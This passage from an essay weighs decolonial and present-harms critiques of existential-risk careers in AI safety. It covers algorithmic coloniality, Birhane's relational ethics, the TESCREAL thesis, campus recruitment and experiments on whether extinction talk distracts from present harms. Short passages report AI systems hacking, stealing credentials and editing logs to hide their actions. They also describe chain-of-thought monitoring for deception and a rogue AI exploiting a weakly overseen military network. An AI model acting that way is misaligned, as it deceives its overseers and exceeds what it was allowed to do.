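# Decolonial and present-harms critiques of existential-risk careers in AI safety

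## What the decolonial critique says about AI and about catastrophe

People who want to work in AI safety often hear that the most useful thing they can do is help prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is the best-known source of this advice. Critics who draw on decolonial theory, which studies how colonial rule continues to shape power and knowledge after it formally ends, reply that the advice starts from the wrong people's fears. Deployed AI systems already injure people through discrimination, surveillance and badly paid data work, and those people have had little say in what the field regards as urgent. Abeba Birhane and Timnit Gebru, two prominent researchers on AI's social effects, cite such injuries to argue that present harms should come first. Decolonial writers ask the more basic question of who gets to define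 a catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk as a threat of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This is the usual definition, and *Extinction of the human species* repeats it. The term therefore covers more than extinction, since a species can survive and still permanently lose its prospects.

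AI safety is harder to define. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception, which covers preventing harm from any kind of AI, with a "Catastrophic Conception" limited wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. In practice, people switch between the two. Wikipedia's article, for example, starts with accidents and misuse, then adds a particular emphasis on existential risks. AI ethics, the neighbouring field, studies fairness, accountability, privacy and power, mostly in systems already in use.

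Cause prioritisation, which connects these fields to a career, means choosing a problem to work on by comparing how large each one is, how neglected it is, and how much extra work would help. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* gives the reasoning that tends to put existential risk near the top, which is that the possible loss is so large that even a tiny cut in its probability could plausibly have a very high expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability). Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation if one counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and vastly more if one includes future generations. The decolonial critics mostly dispute the inputs to this calculation rather than the multiplication itself.

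### From colonialism to algorithms

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) sets out the critique for people who build AI. It defines colonialism as the historical practice in which one people seizes another's territory, exploits its land and labour, and directly controls its social institutions. Coloniality is what remains after that practice ends. The idea comes largely from the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who located colonial power in control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. All of these forms of control can continue after independence. Decolonisation can therefore mean ending foreign rule, which is the territorial sense, or trying to undo the habits of power, language and thought that foreign rule left behind, which is the structural sense. Mohamed and colleagues are concerned with the structural sense. An example is the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa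 Thiong'o's argument against treating English as the unquestioned medium of teaching.

"Decolonial AI" also borrows two terms from the history of empire. A metropole is a centre of power, and a periphery is a place or group that has less power and contests the centre's right to shape its life. The paper suggests that today's technology corporations could count as metropoles, with civil society and consumers on the periphery, which stretches the idea well beyond geography. It uses the term "algorithmic coloniality" for old colonial patterns that recur in how algorithms allocate resources, steer behaviour or reinforce existing discrimination. The paper identifies three forms of algorithmic coloniality and examines them at five "sites".

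Algorithmic oppression is the extension of one group's unjust subordination through automated decision systems, such as predictive policing in New Delhi or the Huduma Namba biometric identity scheme in Kenya. It can happen without anyone intending it. Mohamed and colleagues cite a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used American tool that selected patients for extra medical support. The tool predicted need from past health spending. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the tool underestimated Black patients' needs and selected them less often.

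Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the AI industry takes unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalized. It happens in beta-testing, where early software is tried on real users, and in "ghost work", where a scattered workforce labels training data for very low pay. In extreme cases, prisoners do this labelling. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that ghost work also brings economic development and flexibility, but they note that many of the workers live in former colonies.

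In algorithmic dispossession, rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights among a few. This happens in national policy and AI governance. At the 2019 G20 summit, for example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows, because they believed it left out their interests and priorities. It also happens in international development, where outsiders offer AI as the solution to a poor country's problems without involving the people it is meant to help in its design.

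Beta-testing best illustrates how the parts of the decolonial critique connect. Cambridge Analytica, a British political data firm, developed and tested its tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, intending, according to Mohamed and colleagues, to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly because their data-protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Carrying out a practice on less protected people abroad when the rules at home would forbid or hinder it is called ethics dumping. The tools interfered in the elections and worked against social cohesion. On a decolonial reading, the episode continues a long history in which the British empire also used its colonies as laboratories for new medical and scientific practices. A decolonial critic would have asked early on why the firm's conduct drew international attention only once it affected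 Western democracies.

The chronology only partly supports this account. Kenyans voted in August 2017, nine months after the American presidential election that Cambridge Analytica had worked on, so only the Nigerian campaign could have been a rehearsal for the American one. The point about attention still holds, and it is the point relevant to AI safety. If harms reach the periphery first, a researcher who watches only the metropole gets the warning late.

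### Three tactics, and what they ask of safety work

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics, which they distinguish from solutions. One is a "critical technical practice", a phrase from the AI researcher Philip Agre, in which people continually question the assumptions and politics in the systems they build, rather than leaving such questions to an impact assessment at the end, as is usual. Another is "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. Historians of empire have shown that colonised people's resistance changed minds in the colonising countries, and AI researchers could learn in the same way through dialogue across cultures, documentation of what datasets and models contain, and design work with communities. The paper reports one modest success, in which people affected by a tool that scored online comments for toxicity exposed its limitations, and later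 releases improved.

The last tactic, the renewal of "affective and political communities", is the vaguest, and a lab manager would struggle to turn it into a plan. Developers would act out of solidarity rather than benevolence, as the paper says already happens in groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning community.

Mohamed and colleagues say little about safety, and their criticism is milder than one might expect. They fault the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 meeting of AI researchers and others in California, for concentrating on lethal autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's), though they call both "critical issues". They object that the drafters did not recognise that conflict zones in developing countries feel security risks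 first, and did not address whose values AI would represent or the inequalities that spread its benefits and risks unevenly. This is a little harsh on the principles, which do include items on privacy and on sharing benefits widely, although sharing benefits widely leaves open who decides.

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac include technical AI safety among the areas where they want a critical technical practice to take hold, alongside fairness, diversity, policy and the use of AI as a tool of resistance. They describe the specification problem, the gap between what we want a system to do and what it actually does, and ask who "we" are and who has the power to write the specification. They argue that social safety belongs in the same discussion as technical safety. They don't tell anyone to leave existential-risk work. Mohamed and Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind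 when they wrote the paper with Png, who was at Oxford, though they add that the views are their own. A graduate could accept the whole paper and still take a job in AGI safety, but would then have to answer whose values the system is supposed to follow and who gets hurt first if it fails.

They also acknowledge the theory's weaknesses. Careless use of "metropole" and "periphery" can reduce real lives to "West and the rest" or "powerful and oppressed". They also warn against grand narratives of injustice and speaking for the oppressed. Their own cases show how hard it is to divide the world into metropole and periphery. The American data firm Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, and African Americans bore a disproportionate share of the surveillance, although the city is not geographically on the world's periphery. They propose combining decolonial theory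 with economics, history, psychology and other critical work, which is sensible but makes it harder to tell what decolonial theory alone predicts.

### Whose world is "the world"?

Other writers make the stronger claim that people who speak of the end of the world do so from the standpoint of those whose world has not yet ended.

The critique's philosophical root is the work of the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) distinguishes the human species from "Man", a Western, bourgeois idea of the human being that "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". This overrepresentation treats a part of humanity as the whole, so at each stage of the history Wynter traces, Europeans could speak sincerely of humanity while meaning only some people. Medieval Christendom measured people against the true Christian and contrasted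 them with heretics and infidels. From the Renaissance on, a rational, political Man replaced the Christian, and Europeans cast Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans as his irrational opposite. In the nineteenth century, Man became a biological idea, and the contrast was with supposedly less evolved races.

If that is right, the phrase "the loss of humanity's potential" is suspect, because somebody has to say what the potential was. Wynter objects that universalism has so far been fake, but still wants to secure the well-being of "the human species itself", and counts climate change among the struggles in which that well-being is at stake.

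Work on climate change has developed this idea furthest. Whyte observes in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* that stories of a dreadful future can erase Indigenous peoples. Colonial violence has already transformed their societies, and some of them see the present as the dystopia. Carey makes the general point in *What is the plural of Apocalypse?* that the end of a world is always the end of the world for the people who lose it.

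Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury attacked "white apocalyptic visions" in a 2020 article. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, cites them for the charge of "false universalism", meaning that accounts of a climate apocalypse that supposedly threatens everyone often express the fears of prosperous people in the Global North and sideline environmentalists in the Global South. Mitchell and Chaudhury also criticised writers on human extinction, including the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested in 2008 that it might make sense to stock underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who could survive without industry and start again. They called this "quite literally" a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour for the sake of "whiteness". Hanson replies in *Bizarre Accusations* that the idea was to hire them, and asks how repopulating the world with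 people of colour could promote whiteness.

Hanson is plainly right about the enslavement charge. Nothing in the passage implies force; it says that the inhabitants would need the discipline to wait. There is better support for a weaker complaint, that the passage presents the foragers as a source of skills for the long return to industrial society and doesn't mention what they might want from a rebuilt world.

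Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, applies the decolonial critique to AI. Ali uses "The World" to mean the racially ordered system that European conquest built from 1492 onwards, and argues that fear for the end of the world is at least partly fear for that system, which non-white people increasingly contest. On this view, talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy for keeping white dominance, though "possibly one that is merely rhetorical". Ali sees the same pattern in transhumanism, the hope of enhancing human beings into something greater. Transhumanists divide the enhanced from the merely human, much as colonial thinkers divided the human from the subhuman, and Ali expects the same people to end up on top.

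Ali's evidence is partly demographic and partly genealogical. The people concerned are overwhelmingly white, male and Western, and a 2017 magazine feature on "Earth's Guardians" pictured six of them, all white Europeans. Ali also traces hopes of a machine-made paradise back to the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore. This evidence helps explain who tells the story and where its form came from, but it cannot show whether people will be able to control a very capable AI system. Ali says explicitly that the right lens is political, not philosophical or scientific, and so does not address the question of control, which a graduate choosing a career would most need answered.

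### If everyone dies

Extinction seems to be the one catastrophe that cannot be a parochial concern. If advanced AI killed everyone, it would kill the data labellers, the Kenyan voters and everyone else on whose behalf the critics write. They have as much to lose as a researcher in San Francisco and far less power over the outcome, which seems like a reason for more existential-risk work. Carey's point about plural apocalypses does not answer this argument, because extinction would end all the worlds at once, including the ones that survived colonisation.

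The best reply draws on the clause about lost potential in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. *Democratising Risk* traces the most popular definitions to a "techno-utopian approach", in which failing to realise humanity's potential value is itself an existential catastrophe and people have an overwhelming duty to avoid it. On this approach, it may well be an existential catastrophe if humanity lives in modest comfort for a million years without reaching what Bostrom calls technological maturity, even if nobody is killed. But if a government exterminates an entire people and the rest of the world recovers, that is not an existential catastrophe. Standpoint does decide what counts here, since a member of the exterminated people would be unlikely to classify the two cases this way.

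In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods (2021) find a sharper form of this critique in the work of the theorist Claire Colebrook. She reads Bostrom as wanting above all to preserve the ability he calls intelligence, so that losing it counts as extinction, while the loss of a people is "merely" genocide. Schuster and Woods connect this reading to Wynter, treating intelligence as the new standard for ranking some humans above others. They conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense only if it starts from concrete suffering, such as that caused by colonialism and racism.

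The reply has force against career advice that relies on vast technological futures, but very little against advice that relies only on preventing extinction. Someone can work on AI safety to keep eight billion people from dying without having any opinion about technological maturity. Ranking extinction above genocide need not belittle genocide, because extinction would destroy every people. The reply has intermediate force when the concern is a permanent loss of human control. People who have never had much control over the institutions that govern them might fairly ask how much they would lose, though an AI system that nobody could vote out, strike against or overthrow would presumably be worse than any empire so far.

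The critics make a stronger case about remedies. A danger may threaten everybody equally while the burden of averting it falls on a few. Schuster and Woods note that Bostrom and others have suggested pervasive surveillance as a defence against people bent on destroying the world. Davidson reports a similar worry about apocalyptic politics in general, that people's belief that they can prevent a disaster will come to justify surveillance and military intervention. Communities on the periphery have reason to expect more than their share of such measures, because governments and companies have a history of watching and experimenting on them.

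Davidson thinks the critics should keep talking about the end of the world, because an "apocalypse from below", a vision of the end that oppressed people themselves put forward, can clarify their situation and open up political possibilities, whereas one "from above" does neither. The international-relations scholars Chipato and Chandler are less hopeful. They suspect that even decolonial, Indigenous and Black visions of the future tend to fall back into modern habits of governance and discipline. Davidson's test is meant to judge which movements deserve support. It does not show whether the disaster they fear is coming, but it makes it important to know what people outside the metropole fear.

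Some work on AI safety in Africa is concerned with large-scale risks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) treats AI safety as a matter of significant threats to the security of humanity and the environment, and calls for an African voice in governing them. It also warns that a narrow technical focus among powerful states could leave out the social and economic effects to which Africa is more exposed, which is close to what Mohamed and colleagues said about Asilomar. According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), however, African governments' AI strategies focus mainly on development. Their safety concerns are overwhelmingly near-term, and they give less attention to longer-range dangers such as the concentration of AI power. These priorities may not reflect how people at the periphery rank the risks, because governments wrote the strategies, and to a data labeller in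 Nairobi a government ministry is also a centre of power.

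## The argument for putting present harms first

No critic has set out the case against existential-risk careers as one connected argument. Abeba Birhane and Timnit Gebru supply most of it, in papers, interviews, a joint statement and a magazine essay, usually while arguing about something else. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers have already documented AI systems injuring identifiable people.
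2. The people a technology hurts most should help choose which problems researchers work on.
3. Talk of extinction is speculative, and it helps AI companies avoid liability.
4. Recruiters for existential-risk work send talented people into the companies that build the systems they fear.
5. The ideas behind the movement descend from eugenics.

So a person choosing a career should work on present harms, and against the power of the companies that cause them, rather than on existential risk.

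That conclusion requires only the documented injuries and some reason to rank them above extinction. Of the five premises, only the claim that extinction is speculative supplies such a reason directly. Letting affected people choose would also supply one if they chose present harms. The complaint about recruitment is a reason to avoid certain employers, but a graduate could accept it and still study extinction risk at a university. The eugenics thesis could be entirely wrong without weakening the rest of the argument. Whether existential-risk work draws money and attention away from other work is a separate question. Either way, an individual has to choose, because nobody can spend the same working years on two problems.

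### Injuries that researchers have counted

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias in the American patient-selection tool. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people the tool selected automatically, but would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The team then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Birhane, a cognitive scientist born in Ethiopia, describes a harm that is harder to count. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), she argues that Western technology companies now seek the sort of control that colonial governments took by force, and get it by owning the infrastructure. One example is Facebook's project to map the population density of most of Africa from satellite images. Facebook presented the map as humanitarian, but Birhane objects that the company had appointed itself the authority on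 where Africans live. She also argues that imported AI suits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software.

Advisers who recommend existential-risk work can accept all of this and still say that an extra person would do more good there. The critics have a decent answer, which is that the results of work on present harms can be easier to check. The researchers in Obermeyer's study could test whether their remedy worked, while someone trying to prevent extinction may never find out whether they helped. This is a real advantage, but it isn't a measure of how much is at stake in existential risk.

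### Who gets to choose the problem

The idea that affected people should set priorities rests on Birhane's *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), which proposes a "relational ethics". Birhane traces to Descartes a view of knowledge in which a detached, rational observer studies a world of separate objects. Data science inherits this view when it treats a person as a row of attributes from which to predict a loan default or a crime. She counters it with Afro-feminist thought, the southern African idea of ubuntu (roughly, that a person becomes a person through other people) and work in cognitive science on how bodies and surroundings shape thinking. In all three, people exist and come to know things through their relations with others.

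If so, people who fit comfortably into existing arrangements tend not to notice how those arrangements harm others, while the people harmed can hardly miss it. Birhane concludes that work on an algorithmic system should begin with the groups it harms most, and that they should have a say in whether anyone builds it at all. She also argues that researchers should try to understand why people default or reoffend before trying to predict who will. Because ideas of fairness change, she thinks of ethics as an ongoing practice with no final technical fix.

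Birhane's paper isn't about career choice, and conclusions about careers drawn from it are less secure than the paper's own argument. Experiencing an injustice teaches people about injustices that have happened, but nobody has experienced human extinction. Extinction would also affect everybody, so asking the people affected might not lead to putting present harms first.

A defender of Birhane can reply that if nobody has lived through the catastrophe, researchers in California have no special standing to rank it either, and that a narrow group with similar backgrounds is a poor judge of what everyone should fear. I think that is right, but it only supports a wider vote, which might or might not put present harms first. A wider vote also has risks. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues, including Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, warned that companies can invite communities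 to take part mainly to make a finished decision look legitimate.

### Speculation, liability and the systems of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded within days. They had written the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", their name for language models that string words together by probability without understanding them. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted governments to tackle the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They stressed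 that people and companies cause these harms and that regulators should hold them to account.

Gebru has since put the point more bluntly, complaining in an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, of having to tell the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". She reads the industry's warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview that Goodman (2026) and Nermeen Shaikh published, she accused technology leaders of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

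The way people talk about AI also affects who is held liable for it. Gebru told The Markup in an earlier interview that humanlike descriptions let companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems. If a chatbot is a product, its dangerous answers are defects, which courts have long experience handling. But people who think of it as a mind shift some of the blame from the manufacturer to the machine. Exaggeration can also hurt people directly. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care, where people unfamiliar with it are more likely to accept its mistakes.

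All this runs together two claims, that extinction is speculative and that talking about it is convenient. They can come apart.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* gives the more careful version of the first argument. It accepts near-term forecasting, but argues that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, until planning around them becomes impractical. That was reasonable for events several decades off, but the companies' own timetable is now much shorter. Piper's *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Piper, a journalist, expects each generation of models to do more of the work of designing the next, at a pace and volume that human supervisors can't follow. An automated researcher by 2028 is close enough to plan for by the Noema article's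 own standard.

AI systems have changed too. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code. The evaluation group METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had made as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with coding. Piper describes current systems that carry out elaborate hacks, steal credentials and edit logs to hide what they have done, sometimes without being asked, and points to the large-scale attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

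"Faulty" and "unreliable" describe that behaviour well, but they don't support Gebru's conclusion. AI safety researchers have been warning about systems that ignore their instructions and are capable enough to break into other companies' computers. A weak system that ignored its instructions would only be a nuisance. Gebru's description of the systems as unreliable holds up much better in 2026 than her suggestion that their power is mostly marketing.

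None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the Hugging Face attack seriously, but in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* he says it points to "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". But reasonable doubt about extinction is not enough to justify choosing a career in present harms over one in existential risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths. If Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, the expected toll is still eight million.

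The critics would do better to ask what an extra worker could do about existential risk. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. A graduate might reasonably wonder whether joining the field would reduce that risk at all. Others will take the same admission as a sign that the field needs more people, or people who will try something different.

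### Do the companies mean it?

Gebru's claim about motives deserves a separate hearing, because companies could exploit a danger that is perfectly real.

The cynical version of the claim, that executives invented the apocalypse to sell shares, is poorly supported. Fortune reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers do believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Employees have reasons to defend their employer, so Newport is the better witness. He has no sympathy for the belief, but after talking to sources connected to the companies, he thinks commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. The financial evidence is also mixed. Gebru told Duran that coming share sales and defence contracts gave OpenAI and Anthropic reason to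 amplify the danger, and then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Her explanation fits both outcomes, so it doesn't predict much. Less than two weeks later, Salvaggio reported that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

A milder version of the argument survives, in which the speakers believe what they say. Marks says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which is very close to the coded message Gebru hears. People can sincerely fear a technology, think themselves its safest owners, and get rich by acting on both beliefs. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a highly convenient way to avoid known harms. She notes that the chief executives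 of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. She also notes that AI stocks fell amid the warnings, which would be surprising if the warnings were a sales campaign.

A manufacturer who announces that a product might kill everyone has, if anything, made it harder to avoid liability by pleading ignorance later. Gebru's argument about self-regulation has stronger support. Two days before the interview that Goodman published, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards.

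But fear of extinction can also lead to demands that the companies would hate. Piper responds to the charge that such warnings serve the industry by arguing that the public would try to stop the automation of AI research if it understood the plan. She is convinced of this, and wants to regulate "the people spending billions to build a machine god". In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies.

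### From the student club to the lab

The charge about recruitment is the part of the argument most relevant to graduates. Gebru made it in a 2022 WIRED essay on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. She named 80,000 Hours and argued that people who say they fear powerful AI have funded and staffed the race to build it.

A 2023 report in the Anchorage Daily News describes how the recruitment worked. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to work against rogue AI. Its university fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year, with $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Within about eighteen months, AI safety groups had appeared on some 20 American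 and European campuses. They taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI start-ups or safety nonprofits. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organise the Stanford group, wrote that it would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", partly to protect its reputation. The foundation's strategy was for young people to join the top companies and press for change from inside.

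So the critics are right that some of the pipeline led to the labs, as its designers intended. The report has no figures on how many students went to companies rather than nonprofits, or on how many of those who joined companies made models more powerful rather than studying their risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that racist algorithms deserve a robust response, but that they and the larger risks both arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. The foundation chose the larger risks because others were neglecting them. Levine's explanation fits the patient-selection tool only loosely, since the tool predicted spending as its makers had asked, and their mistake was choosing spending as the thing to predict.

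The usual defence of joining a lab is that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Alex Turner tested that defence as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes trying to stop Google from signing a classified AI contract with the Pentagon on terms that didn't rule out autonomous weapons or mass profiling. He messaged executives, gathered signatures and drafted a framework that would have restricted what the military could do with the company's models. Google signed the contract without making any binding concession to the objecting employees, and Turner quit without another job. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has argued that a seat at the table lets you help decide safety questions when they arise, but Turner can find little that it has achieved.

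This is better evidence for Gebru's premise than the recruitment figures, and it comes from someone in the existential-risk camp. It isn't decisive, because by Turner's own account Anthropic kept to its ethical commitments under the same kind of pressure. He concludes that society can't rely on principled insiders, which is consistent with insiders sometimes succeeding.

Turner's example also fits poorly with the critics' conclusion. Killings by immigration officers in January 2026 prompted his campaign, and he gave up his job over what AI might do to people now. Yet when the argument about extinction resumed that September, he still ranked extinction as the greater danger. His essay explains how one contract raises both concerns. Overseers can often detect deception by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google can't read it on a sealed military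 network, and by default the military won't have people trained to do so. Turner thinks such a network would be an attractive target for a rogue AI because it combines weak oversight with access to powerful people and infrastructure.

The employees' letter to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left out their opposition to warrantless surveillance of people outside the United States, because they thought a narrower request was more likely to succeed. Turner now regrets this and says that protecting only Americans was too little to ask for. His regret would interest a decolonial reader because the people whose protection the employees gave up had no part in the negotiation.

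### The eugenics thesis

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the hope of building AGI grew out of a family of movements with roots in eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in different ways, to technology that will transform or surpass humanity. Rationalism here refers to a community devoted to improving its members' reasoning, and longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

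The historical argument starts with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later transhumanists replaced controlled breeding with genetic and digital enhancement that individuals would choose for themselves, and some of them, or their followers, went on to promote, fund or build AGI. Gebru and Torres contend that the old prejudices about race, class and disability persisted, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity now helps companies escape accountability.

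James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the TESCREAL thesis in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), after Torres and Gebru had begun using the acronym in public but before their paper appeared. Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Sennesh argued that the thesis treats people who disagree with one another as a single conspiracy and ignores the long left-wing tradition of hoping that technology will transform human life. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* records an event at which Torres explained the acronym in a way that partly answers them. Torres said that the same names kept turning up, that Nick Bostrom, for instance, had ties to several of the movements, and that listing every such connection throughout a paper was unmanageable. That justifies a shorthand for a social network, but it doesn't show that everyone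 in the network holds the same beliefs. Effective altruists who want to slow AI down plainly disagree with enthusiasts who want to speed it up.

A simpler objection, which Ali's genealogy also faced, is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, a eugenicist, built much of modern statistics, and researchers use those methods to show that algorithms discriminate. Gebru and Torres would answer that they are describing attitudes that persist, and there is some evidence for that. In January 2023 an old message surfaced in which Bostrom had asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised for a slur in it but, according to the Anchorage Daily News, for little else. Mukobi's group stopped giving away Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, regarded the message as Bostrom's failure and not the movement's.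 Episodes like this are a good reason to care who runs the field.

The most useful argument in Gebru and Torres's paper is about safety testing, and it doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but AGI has no such purpose because its builders want it to do everything. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test such a system for safety, and that researchers should build tools for defined tasks instead. Many people who work on extinction risk would agree with them.

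### The career the critics offer instead

As an alternative, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after leaving Google. She says the company fired her over the stochastic parrots paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. *Deep Unlearning* (Democracy Now!, 2026) describes DAIR as a group of academics, activists and engineers whose research is based on the belief that technology should benefit everyone. Its researchers work outside the large companies and try to start from what particular communities need.

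One example of this work is a dataset that Raesetja Sefala, who grew up in a South African township, built with Gebru and other colleagues. Apartheid forced Black South Africans into segregated townships, but official statistics put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category, which makes it hard to tell whether the gap between them is widening. To separate the two, the team combined 6,768 satellite images taken between 2006 and 2017 with building locations and land-use records, and labelled each area as wealthy, non-wealthy, non-residential or vacant. Other teams had spent more than a million dollars labelling datasets a seventh of the size. Sefala's team had very little money, which Gebru would probably count in the project's favour. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that researchers can't innovate by pretending to have all the data, chips and resources in the world.

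Planners and residents can use the dataset, and residents can tell the researchers when a label is wrong. Graduates have difficulty finding jobs doing this work. DAIR began with $3.7 million from foundations, less than a hundredth of what Open Philanthropy had put into its talent pipeline by 2023.

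## Does existential-risk work crowd out work on present harms?

A funding gap like the one between DAIR and Open Philanthropy doesn't show that existential-risk work took anything from work on present harms, though such gaps lead many critics to call existential risk a distraction. Crowding out means that work on present harms would have received more if existential-risk work had received less. In one version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that critics who argue this need evidence that the talk caused the hype, when it may be simpler to suppose that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the investment made people worry. Even with that evidence, it wouldn't follow that the hype took anything away from work on present harms.

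The charge of distraction combines four claims, and evidence for one does little for the others:

- Hearing about extinction makes the public worry less about present harms. An experiment can test this by giving some people warnings of extinction and comparing their worries with everyone else's.
- Governments and companies drop or weaken measures against present harms because extinction has taken their place on the agenda. The evidence would be a particular measure and a record of why it failed.
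- Donors pay for existential-risk work with money that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Grants that moved from one to the other would show it.
- People who would have worked on present harms go into AI safety instead. To confirm that, someone would have to find out what similar people do when they don't enter AI safety.

### What five headlines do to public concern

The claim about attention has the best evidence, because Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. Across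 the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In that study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

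One result from the second study that critics could fairly cite was probably noise. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). The third study was larger, and each participant rated every kind of outcome instead of one chosen at random. There the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

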